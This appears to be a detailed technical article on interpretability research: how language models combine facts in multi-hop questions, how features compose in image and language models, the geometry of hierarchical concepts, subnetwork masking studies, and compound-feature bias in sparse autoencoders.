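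Khandelwal and Pavlick tested their own readings in a similar way. They took a hidden state from a run that turned one word into the German for its opposite and copied it into a run that turned another word into the Spanish for its opposite. Support for the second word's Spanish opposite dropped, and support for the first word's rose. The patches had less effect on questions where the logit lens had found no bridge. This is some evidence that the lens had detected a real difference between questions, though the effects were also small in several tasks where it had found a bridge.

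### When the answer appears before the bridge

If a model works stepwise, one might expect the bridge to become readable in an earlier layer than the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using questions with two to four steps and two open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe it, and checked whether the description contained the bridge or the answer. They included only questions for which the model answered both the full question and each step on its own correctly.

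For Llama 3 8B, the average earliest layer at which they could decode each item was:

| Steps in the question | First bridge, read at the starting entity | Final answer, read at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In two-step questions, the bridge (the intermediate answer) becomes readable at an earlier layer than the final answer, as expected, but in four-step questions the final answer becomes readable before the first bridge. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They propose that early layers recall many things that fit the question, including likely final answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them.

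An answer readable in layer 4 may be only a good guess, since the question's wording already narrows down the possible answers. Liu and colleagues therefore disturbed hidden states in the early layers to see which ones mattered. In GPT-J, the older and weaker model, disturbing the last tokens did more damage than disturbing the starting entity. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the last tokens did much less damage. The early answer thus seems to influence the output, but less in the better model.

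These results undermine the argument that a model has skipped the intermediate steps if the answer shows up first. The model computes at different positions in parallel, so a guess at the end of the question can coexist with a stepwise computation that starts at the beginning and later confirms or replaces the guess. The Dallas experiments still hold, because they concern two-step questions and test the bridge by changing it.

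### Explaining a particular answer

Someone might explain a model's answer of "Austin" by saying that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas. Both facts are true and the answer follows from them, but the model did not necessarily reach it that way. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this explanation describes one of at least two routes to the answer. When Llama 3 3B gives a film director's birth year, the corresponding explanation may include a step that the model never performed.

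If a stepwise model has the wrong director for a film, correcting that fact should also correct its answer about the director's birth year, whereas a direct model would keep giving the old year. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues in which models still answered some multi-step questions correctly after losing the fact needed for the first step. Anyone who had explained those answers by that fact would have wrongly predicted that removing it would change them.

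The form of a question doesn't reliably show whether a model works out the intermediate step. Questions about opposites and film directors gave different results in the same model, and so did prompts with two examples and prompts with twenty. Researchers therefore have to test the specific kind of question and model they want to explain. If swapping the intermediate answer, or bridge, changes the final answer to match, the model is at least partly using the stepwise route. If no tool finds a bridge, the model may not compute one, or the tools may miss it. Trying a second lens and copying whole hidden states can help to tell which.

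Asking the model to write out its steps also doesn't settle whether it works out the intermediate step. When Zahedi and colleagues had Gemma-3-4B-it reason step by step, the correct answer was often the top word in its hidden states before it had written any reasoning. This happened for 89–92% of questions that required retrieving a single fact and 39–63% of those that required several steps. Wrong alternatives appeared this early at most 5% of the time. The answer emerged during the last written steps only in ordering puzzles. For many of the other questions, the model could have reached its answer first and written the derivation afterwards.

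## Why knowing two facts does not guarantee combining them

A model that learns that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing has enough information to say where Russ's spouse was born. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans tested whether models can do this, using 693 invented triplets like this one so that no model could have already seen the combined fact. They fine-tuned (trained further) Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on many paraphrases of the single facts. For 450 of the triplets, the training data also included the combined question, answered both directly and step by step, to teach the models how to combine such facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts.

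The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They also did well on the 243 new combined questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, a failure that has become known as the two-hop curse. The two open models gave the correct city about the same probability as a city chosen at random from the other answers.

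### When models can combine new facts

The curse weakens if the model already knows one of the facts from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts that link invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that also required a fact the model might already know, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out any intermediate steps. It knew only about 65% of the second facts, so perfect combining would have scored around 65%. Since the people are invented, this is good evidence that the model can combine facts internally. But the new fact always came first, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could use a new fact as the second step.

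Accuracy also rose above chance when both new facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence that the model combines facts, because a model that reads about Russ and Showing together can learn to associate them directly. Putting the facts in the prompt helped too, even when they were mixed with ten unrelated triplets. Attention can then reach both facts, so the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

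### The second lookup may come too late

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. The layers run in order, so if the model identifies Lennon in layer 20 but stores the fact about his wife in layer 10, it can't go back to retrieve that fact.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for such delays in six LLaMA and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used Patchscopes to find the first layer in which they could decode the bridge (here, Lennon) at the end of the song's title. In Llama 3 8B, this was on average layer 9 for questions the model answered correctly and layer 12 for questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts. But in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier for the questions they got wrong.

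They also tried to repair the failures with a method they call back-patching. While the model processed a question, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same word, then let the model continue from there. This sends the information through some of the layers a second time. For 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the word, at least one such copy produced the correct answer. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 possible pairs of layers to try, so some of these successes may be luck. The result shows that many failures can be repaired, but it doesn't show how many happened because information appeared too late in the layers.

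Late retrieval of the first fact can't by itself explain the results with invented facts. If training stored each fact in a random layer, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by accident, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried forcing the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the early layers on the first facts and only later layers on the second facts. They then trained the whole model on the combined questions, but performance on new combinations stayed close to chance.

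In another experiment, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge in layer 10. It learned to do so for the triplets it had practised combining, but not for the others, so the experiment doesn't show whether an early bridge would have been enough for new questions.

### Later layers may not have learned to look facts up

A fact can also be unusable in later layers because training never taught those layers to retrieve it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this in a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 made-up entities. They used 95% of the facts to build two-step training questions. The network saw the remaining 5% only as single facts. Let us call the two groups practised and unpractised. Combining them gives four kinds of test question, all of them new to the network:

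| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Network that reuses its layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | 100% | 100% |
| unpractised | practised | improves late in training | 97% |
| practised | unpractised | near chance | 97% |
| unpractised | unpractised | near chance | 84% |

The ordinary network could therefore start from an unpractised fact but not finish with one.

The logit lens suggested that the network had identified the bridge by layer 5. To check whether it represented the bridge consistently, Zhang and colleagues replaced the hidden state there with one from a different fact that led to the same entity. If the answer stayed correct, the two states were interchangeable. Early in training, they mostly weren't. Swaps using states from practised facts later began to work, just as the network began to answer new questions made from such facts. Swaps using states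 from unpractised facts then began to work too, as accuracy rose on questions that start with an unpractised fact. The first step therefore seemed to work, so the problem had to lie in the second.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the network has learned where Hay was born but can't retrieve this fact in the layers where the two-step question requires it. When the network is asked directly for Hay's birthplace, the lower layers retrieve "Showing" by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. When it is asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the lower layers retrieve "Hay", so the upper layers have to look up Hay's birthplace. They have learned to do this only for facts that served as a second step in training.

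In support of this, they found that a single matrix could convert the layer-5 state into the final one almost perfectly for single questions, but much less well for two-step questions. In a more direct test, they trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, using hidden states for the entity and the relation as input instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had been failing, although this extra training included no two-step questions.

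A simpler fix is to loop the network, running the same four layers twice, so that the layers that retrieve a fact in the first pass are available again in the second. The last column of the table gives the results. Looping also helped on natural-language questions built from Wikidata, where a Llama-style network scored 74% when only the second fact was unpractised and 62% when both were.

This account could also explain why back-patching works. After the bridge is moved to an earlier layer, it passes through layers that can look up the second fact, whether the original failure came from a late first step or from knowledge missing in the later layers.

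### New facts may be in a form that the next step cannot use

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Zhiyun Shi instead attributes the problem to how the model learns the first fact. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model can repeat this but still can't name her country's head of state. Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches the model to output the word "Japan", but the next step needs a hidden state like the one the model has after reading "Japan".

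Shi tested this on 213 questions in which the edited fact comes first and the model may already know the second. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30% correctly. In layer 24 of 28, the hidden state at the end of the phrase describing the bridge (such as "the country of citizenship of" the woman) was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before the edit.

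Shi then took the original model's hidden state for the new entity from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan" and inserted it at the end of that phrase. On fill-in-the-blank questions, this raised the accuracy of models edited by various existing methods from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the improvement depended on which entity was inserted. The edited models could evidently still perform the second step, at least for many of the questions.

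When Shi inserted entities into the unedited Qwen model, the insertions helped in layers 2 to 10 but not in late layers. So a bridge has to appear early enough, as well as in the right form.

Shi's proposed training method, LEGIBLE, adds a penalty for the difference between the two states:

L = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the edited model's hidden state at the end of the phrase, and e is the original model's state for "Japan" in the neutral sentence, both from the same layer. The penalty is zero when h and e are identical. A similar term discourages changes to what the model represents for other people. The training includes no two-step questions.

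LEGIBLE raised accuracy on the 213 questions from 30% to 71%, above the 54% that the unedited model scored on the same chains with their original facts. Facts learned in pretraining can also be stored in a form that later steps can't easily use. In a separate test on facts that Qwen already knew, rewriting the first fact with LEGIBLE raised accuracy from 75% to 89% without adding any information.

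The scoring was fairly generous, since an answer counted if the model gave the right name for either of two versions of the question. Under a stricter rule that also rejected answers naming the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE scored 50%, compared with 35% for the model's own knowledge. The method also had a side effect: the model still got right only 66% of the facts it had known about other people or things with the same relation, although this was better than the 42% after ordinary fine-tuning.

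LEGIBLE also raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the test with invented people and real things from 17% to 49%. Accuracy was 67% when the question named the real thing. Someone who checks only whether a fine-tuned model can state a new fact couldn't predict these differences.

### Which explanation is right?

Zhang and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, and the failures occurred when the second fact was unpractised. Shi edited pretrained models, and the bridge was always an entity the models had already learned. Those models had probably used Japan as an intermediate step many times during pretraining, so their later layers may not have had the gap that Zhang and colleagues found. Each explanation could be right in its own setting. Neither experiment covers the original failure, where both facts and the bridge are new.

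The most useful test would reverse the order of the known and new facts. The model would start from a fact it learned in pretraining, such as which country a real person comes from, and then have to use an invented fact about that country. If the main problem is the form of the bridge, the model should often succeed, because it learned the first fact in pretraining. If the later layers need training with the second fact, the model should usually fail.

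Shi's results include something close to this. When the edited fact came last, the model gave the right answer 81–89% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning alone. This may not count against the need for practice, because the correct answer was the phrase that fine-tuning had just trained the model to produce. Ordinary fine-tuning also spoiled more than half of the model's related facts, so the model may have been producing that phrase too readily. A fairer test would teach a model many second facts at once, so that it had to choose the right one.

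Inserting hidden states could also separate the explanations when all the people and facts are invented. After a model has learned about Russ and Hay, researchers could take its hidden state for "Hay" from a neutral sentence and insert it where the model should have identified Russ's spouse. If the model then answers correctly, even when the state is inserted at the layer where the first step normally finishes, the form of the first step's result was probably the problem. If inserting it works only at earlier layers, the later layers probably can't look up Hay's birthplace.

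Experiments on networks trained from scratch suggest that both problems are real. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that running the layers twice isn't always enough. Its plain looped network correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions about entities that had never appeared in a two-step sentence. The training data had only two or four two-step sentences per single fact, compared with about seven in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

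They then changed what passes from the first run to the second. Their network, Baton, converts its prediction for the bridge back into an input embedding, the vector that the network would receive if the word were in the text. When they trained Baton to predict only the answers, two of its three versions became almost perfect. When they passed on the hidden state instead of the embedding in one of these versions, accuracy dropped to 2%. That state still predicted the correct bridge at least 99.9% of the time, so it contained the right information, but in a form that the second run could not use.

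Shi found that training towards a word's input embedding did not help. This need not contradict Baton, which supplies raw embeddings at the start of a pass, because Shi's target was in a late layer, where a model doesn't normally encounter them. The right way to represent a word probably depends on which layer has to use it.

The second step can fail even when the bridge is in the right form. When Zhang and Chen trained the most successful version of Baton to predict every word, as language models do, average accuracy on the new questions peaked at 78% and then fell to 49%. The network still recalled all the relevant single facts and usually found the bridge. Supplying the correct bridge embedding raised final accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the decline came from the second step. The cause is still unknown.

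A repair can also work through a shortcut. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, also studied the mismatch between a bridge as output and as input. They added training examples in which the network has to output the same entity it receives. This let small transformers answer two-step questions without training on any. In the simplest version of the task, with one relation for each step, accuracy was close to 100%.

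The same trick worked in a model with no second step, which adds up a learned vector for each input word and converts the sum into scores for the possible answers. Lin and colleagues proved that training can lead this model to link Russ directly to Showing. Hay's vector has to raise the scores of both "Hay" and "Showing", and because training favours solutions that share structure, Russ's vector comes to raise both as well. The transformers produced similar patterns of scores, and their accuracy also fell as the number of first-step relations grew from one to nine. They may therefore have used the same shortcut. If so, aligning the two forms of the bridge improved their answers without making them work step by step.

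### How much data and depth a network needs

Longer chains of facts require much more training. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a network with the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The questions used 20 relations and could start from any of 100 people. Training included every individual fact but none of the test questions.

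| Steps | Training questions that were enough | Share of all possible questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% |

With half as many questions, accuracy was only about 5% for three steps and 6% for four. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. Three chain lengths are limited evidence for this, but it is plausible because each extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences of relations by 20. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough even for four-step chains, so the variety of combinations mattered more than the number of facts in each chain.

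Training the network on shorter questions first also helped, cutting the number of four-step questions it needed from two million to 100,000. Mixing the shorter questions in from the start brought only modest gains.

Activation patching showed that the four-step network worked through the chain layer by layer. Changing the first intermediate person mattered most in the first layer, the second mainly in layers two and three, and the third later still. A network that works this way needs more layers for longer chains. Yao and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the number of layers L for a chain of k steps:

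L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits used for each number, d is the size of a hidden state and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on which person the question starts from, and it applies to the hardest sets of relations. For the network they used, with 768 numbers per hidden state, 12 heads and, say, 16 bits, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula doesn't require a second layer until the chain has more than a million steps. The proof shows that the required depth must eventually grow in proportion to the chain's length, but for chains of realistic length the patching results are better evidence.

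The training data also has to cover the right entities. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, 2026) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies they wrote of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of these people, they added text that combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend. The other group had only ordinary biographies, and its members' friends and enemies all belonged to that group too.

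They tried nine ways of adding the combined facts. With the best one, accuracy reached 76% on two-step questions about people in the first group who had been left out of the later question-answering training. For the second group, accuracy never rose above 2%. Text that always named the friend did not help by itself. The models seemed to need examples that didn't name the friend, like the test questions.

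Even the 76% may overstate how well the models combined facts. The added text covered the same people as the test, so the models may have memorised some of the combined facts. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1–2% in every case.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can't combine facts about people it has never encountered in combined contexts. The experiment with invented people and real things suggests a narrower rule. Llama 3 8B had never encountered Nadia Hassan-Virtanen in such a context, but it could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language. It had encountered Scala, the bridge between the two facts. In Karmim and colleagues' second group, the model hadn't encountered the bridges in combined contexts either. Prior exposure may therefore matter mainly for the bridge and the second fact, as it did in the four-way test above.

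Supplying the facts in the prompt makes retrieval easier but doesn't guarantee success either. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of text. In one test, the models read the birth years of three people, then read that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three. They had to give the birth year of one of the second three. The prompt was about 100 tokens long, and most models scored within five percentage points of the 33% expected from guessing among the three years. The transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, but they lost most of this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Even then, transformers could recall a directly stated birth year at least 99.5% of the time.

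These models had received no training in following instructions or reasoning. The version of Llama 3 8B that combined facts from its prompt had been instruction-tuned and trained on far more text. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-step examples early in pretraining, so that a model learns to combine facts while it is still acquiring them. The 64 runs don't test this advice because they all used the same text. The advice does fit the finding that networks learn long chains from far less data if they learn short ones first.

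## How simple features build complex ones, and whether subtasks occupy separate parts

A network that answers a two-hop question step by step has to feed the result of one lookup into the next. Image networks build up objects similarly, with each layer combining patterns that earlier layers detected. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) followed this process in InceptionV1, which recognises objects in photographs, by reading the weights between its neurons.

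### From curves to cars

An early layer of InceptionV1 contains neurons that each respond to curves at a different angle. Their input comes mostly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors. The weights from a simple curve detector to a full one form a five-by-five grid, one for each relative position in the image, and the positive weights trace the shape of the curve. The full detector therefore responds when short pieces of curve lie along this shape. Neurons in the next layer use these curves to detect circles and other complex shapes.

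A car detector in a later layer responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Its response depends on both the parts and their arrangement, so the same wheels placed above the windows should excite it much less. The network takes more steps to detect dog heads. Over three layers, it keeps separate neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each group inhibits the other. It then combines the two groups in neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

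Olah and colleagues tested their account of the curve detectors by setting the weights of a replacement by hand, and the replacement behaved much like the original. For the car detector, they only inspected the weights, which show what excites the neuron but not how much the network's final answer depends on it.

In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is an example of superposition, which makes the weights much harder to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

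### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The Anthropic researchers who swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how the model names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In their attribution graphs, features for smallness and features for opposites together led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and determined which word for "large" the model produced. The researchers then replaced each of these three ingredients separately:

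| Ingredient | Replacement | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "opposite" → "synonym" | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | "small" → "hot" | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | one language → another | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

The features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This would be unexpected if the model had stored each word's opposite separately for each language. The result is evidence that the model gives the right answers, represents the component concepts separately and uses them.

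However, replacing the operation required turning the "synonym" features up to six times their normal strength. The features can therefore control the operation, but they may not do so alone in ordinary use. The model also doesn't treat the languages entirely equally, because the features for "large" promote English words more directly than French or Chinese ones. The "opposite" features work partly by changing which positions attention draws on, which the graphs don't show.

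Other text gave similar results. Translations of the same paragraph shared many more features in the model's middle layers than in its first and last ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese.

### How broader and narrower concepts fit together

The model can replace "small" without replacing "opposite" because neither concept includes the other. Many concepts are nested, however: every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed that a narrower concept's vector consists of the broader concept's vector plus a perpendicular step. In a simple case with three dimensions:

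```
animal = (1,  0, 0)
mammal = (1,  1, 0)
dog    = (1,  1, 1)
bird   = (1, -1, 0)
```

The dot product with "animal" is 1 for all four, so moving from "mammal" to "bird" changes the kind of animal but not how strongly "animal" is represented. The dot product with "mammal" is 2 for "mammal" and "dog" and 0 for "bird", so one dot product is enough to check whether something is a mammal.

Park and colleagues proved that perpendicular steps follow from their definition of a concept vector. They then used WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, to estimate vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3, and reported that these vectors fitted the theory. They derived the concept vectors from the output layer, which has one vector for each token. Before comparing the concept vectors, they applied whitening, a transformation that makes the token vectors vary equally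 in every direction.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that almost any categories would pass this test. They found the same perpendicular steps for groups of unrelated objects and even for an output layer with random, untrained weights. The directions for joy and sadness were also perpendicular, though one would expect them to be opposite.

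The step from a category's vector to a member's vector can be perpendicular to the category's vector even when the category means nothing. Suppose a vocabulary has six letters whose vectors have length one and are all perpendicular to each other, and we call a, b and c "bleggs". If the vector for "blegg" is the average of the three, its dot product with itself is 1/3, and so is its dot product with a. The step from "blegg" to a is therefore perpendicular to "blegg". Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the three vectors, for which this relation fails, but the average fits Park and colleagues' definition. Gemma 2B has only 2,048 dimensions for a much larger vocabulary, so whitening can't make all its token vectors exactly perpendicular. It can come close, because the cosine similarity of two random vectors in that many dimensions is typically about 0.02.

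Whitening may still be useful. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that, without whitening, a sparse autoencoder found no coherent features in output vectors. But perpendicular steps alone are poor evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives a more demanding test. Words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, and this association falls off roughly exponentially with WordNet distance. In an example with only two pairs of words, "bird" and "fish", and "flower" and "tree", a is a word's association with itself, b is its association with the other member of its pair, and c is its association with each word in the other pair, where a > b > c. Simple word vectors such as word2vec depend on the main directions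 (eigenvectors) of this table of associations. The direction that separates animals from plants has strength a + b − 2c, and the direction that separates birds from fish has strength a − b. The first is larger by 2(b − c), so the broad distinction comes before the narrow one. The paper proves that the same ordering holds for larger trees in which every branch splits in two.

Gemma 2B's output vectors matched this order much better than when Nava and Wyart shuffled the words. So the vectors reflect the hierarchy, but the way words occur together may be enough to explain this, without any special mechanism for nested concepts.

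Nava and Wyart also paired concepts with the wrong parents and found that the steps were no longer nearly perpendicular. This doesn't answer Golechha and colleagues, because the same thing happens with meaningless categories. If d, e and f are "rubes", the dot product of "rube" with the step from "rube" to a is −1/3 instead of zero, only because a is not on the list of rubes.

None of these tests shows whether a model uses the hierarchy when it answers a question. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, examined this in the middle layers of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map between the hidden states of narrower and broader concepts, such as Japan and Eastern Asia. They used the map to calculate a direction for each broader concept, then tested the method on branches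 they had left out. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right broader concept for 52–93% of items, depending on the subject. To test whether the model uses these directions, Sakata and colleagues subtracted one and added another, for instance replacing "part of France" with "part of Germany" in the hidden states for "Paris". This made the new answer more likely than the old one in 35–67% of cases. The edit could change the model's answer for Hank Aaron from baseball player to soccer player, but it could not change the answer for LeBron James to tennis player.

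Directions that identify a concept can still fail to change the model's answer. On a set of organisms that all four models knew, the directions for Qwen3 14B identified the right group 80% of the time but changed the answer only 12% of the time. Classifications at different levels can also contradict each other. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but then placed them among the fish. This shouldn't happen if the vector for "cetacean" reliably contained the one for "mammal", although the error could come from the fitted directions rather than the model.

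### Removing one subtask at a time

A network could also be compositional in its weights, with separate parts for separate subtasks. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, call this structural compositionality. In one of their tasks, a network sees four images, each with two shapes, and has to pick the odd one out. In the other three, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network could check "inside" and "contact" separately, or it could compare each image with a stored template for the whole arrangement. They distinguished these possibilities in four steps:

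1. They trained a network on the full task and then froze its weights.
2. They trained a mask, which decides whether to keep each weight or set it to zero, so that the remaining subnetwork could judge "inside" regardless of contact. A penalty encouraged the mask to keep few weights.
3. They tested this subnetwork on images where the odd one out broke only the "inside" rule, and on images where it broke only the "contact" rule.
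4. They returned to the full network, removed the weights that the mask had kept, and ran both tests again.

If the network has a separate part for "inside", the subnetwork should do better on the "inside" test than on the "contact" test, and removing it should reduce performance more on "inside" than on "contact". If the network relies on a template for the whole arrangement, removing the subnetwork should reduce performance equally on both tests.

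The other image tasks paired each of these rules with a rule about the number of shapes. In the language tasks, the network had to pick out a sentence whose subject and verb, or noun and reflexive pronoun, didn't agree in number ("the senator … are young"). The two subtasks were to recognise whether each word in the pair was singular or plural.

Lepori and colleagues used two convolutional image networks, ResNet50 and the larger Wide ResNet50, and BERT-Small, a transformer with four layers. A Vision Transformer never reached 90% accuracy on the image tasks, so they left it out. The subnetworks did better on their own subtask in every case, but the removals gave a more mixed picture:

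| Network | Subtasks whose removal had a significantly unequal effect | Subtasks whose removal differed significantly from the same removal in an untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Wide ResNet50 | 2 of 6 | not tested |
| BERT-Small | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Separation was far from universal, although with only three trained networks for each task, the study could easily have missed a true difference. In ResNet50 networks trained on number and contact, removing the "contact" part left much of the ability to judge number intact, but removing the "number" part gave little sign of separation. A network may therefore have a distinct part for one subtask and spread the other over many of its weights.

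Pretraining made the separation of subtasks more consistent in BERT-Small, though two of the three pretrained networks failed to learn one of the pronoun tasks. Pretraining had no clear benefit in ResNet50, which Lepori and colleagues had pretrained to recognise altered versions of the same image.

### Whether the mask search creates the separation

Searching for a mask is a kind of training. The search selects from millions of weights, and earlier studies found subnetworks that perform well even in networks with random weights. A subnetwork that detects "inside" might therefore be a product of the search rather than a part the original network used.

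Lepori and colleagues tested this by searching for masks in untrained networks. They again found subnetworks that did better on the chosen subtask, and for ResNet50 these were about as selective as those from trained networks. A subnetwork's good performance in the third step is therefore almost no evidence of structure in the original ResNet50.

The removal test is better evidence, because the search doesn't train the remaining weights to do the other subtask. In untrained ResNet50 networks, removing the subnetwork left accuracy on both subtasks at chance. In untrained BERT-Small networks, removing it often hurt the other subtask more than the one the subnetwork was meant to perform. The trained BERT-Small networks behaved very differently, and this difference is the best support for structural compositionality in these experiments.

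For ResNet50, however, the control is weaker than it looks, because an untrained network can't do either subtask, so neither ability can survive the removal. The choice of search settings also favoured the trained networks. For each of their subtasks, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the largest gap after removal on validation data. They then reused those settings for the untrained networks. A fairer control would choose the best settings separately for each kind of network. Another useful control would search trained networks for a subtask that their training never required. If removing that "part" also had a selective effect, the method would be creating at least some of the separation.

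Repeating the search gives some idea of how arbitrary the masks are. In one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and "number", at least 96% of the weights chosen by any of three searches for "inside" were chosen by all three. For "number", the figure was between 13% and 52%, depending on the layer. The three searches for "inside" started from the same settings, which may have steered them towards the same weights. The weights for the two subtasks overlapped by 3–12% in the layers that process the image and by up to 32% in the final layers.

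### Using the same part in different tasks

A part can be separate without being reusable. Lepori and colleagues trained a new network for each pair of rules, so their results can't show whether one network would use the same part for "inside" in two tasks. They describe a 2021 study by Csordás and colleagues that looked for reuse. A network trained on both addition and multiplication had separate subnetworks for the two operations. But on SCAN, the test with commands such as "jump twice", subnetworks that worked on one portion of the data often failed on another. Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks don't combine their parts flexibly enough to generalise fully. Lepori and colleagues point out, however, that the study never searched for a part that carries out a single operation such as "twice", which might have worked on both portions.

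Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a clearer example of reuse. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and the model combines the two to get 95. The second set includes a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Anthropic researchers found that this feature was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation ended, and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. If volume 1 appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted the year as 1998 instead of 1995, matching the last digit of 9 plus 9.

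The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default, but they also activate features that lead to 27 when the context shows that multiplication follows. The researchers could trace how the model used these features once it was adding, but not how it recognised that a citation called for addition.

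## Whether sparse autoencoders find basic concepts or compounds

The features for "Texas", "opposite" and sums ending in 5 in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a learned dictionary, so the explanations that use them depend on the quality of its entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may learn separate entries for "red" and "triangle" or a single entry for "red triangle", and the usual training objective can favour the single entry.

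### Why a compound can be cheaper

An SAE's encoder turns a hidden state x into a list of activations f, one for each feature. Its decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, to rebuild the hidden state:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, b_enc and b_dec are constant vectors, and σ sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

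L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets its weight. A common choice for S is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations. The directions must have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

Suppose the vector for red is (1, 0) and the vector for triangle is (0, 1), so the hidden state for a red triangle is (1, 1). Two separate features rebuild it with an activation of 1 each, giving an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing along the diagonal rebuilds it equally well with an activation of √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) proves that the L1 penalty has this bias toward compounds whatever the strengths of the two concepts. It also shows that TopK SAEs, which keep only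 the k largest activations for each input, have the same bias, because a compound takes up one of the k places instead of two.

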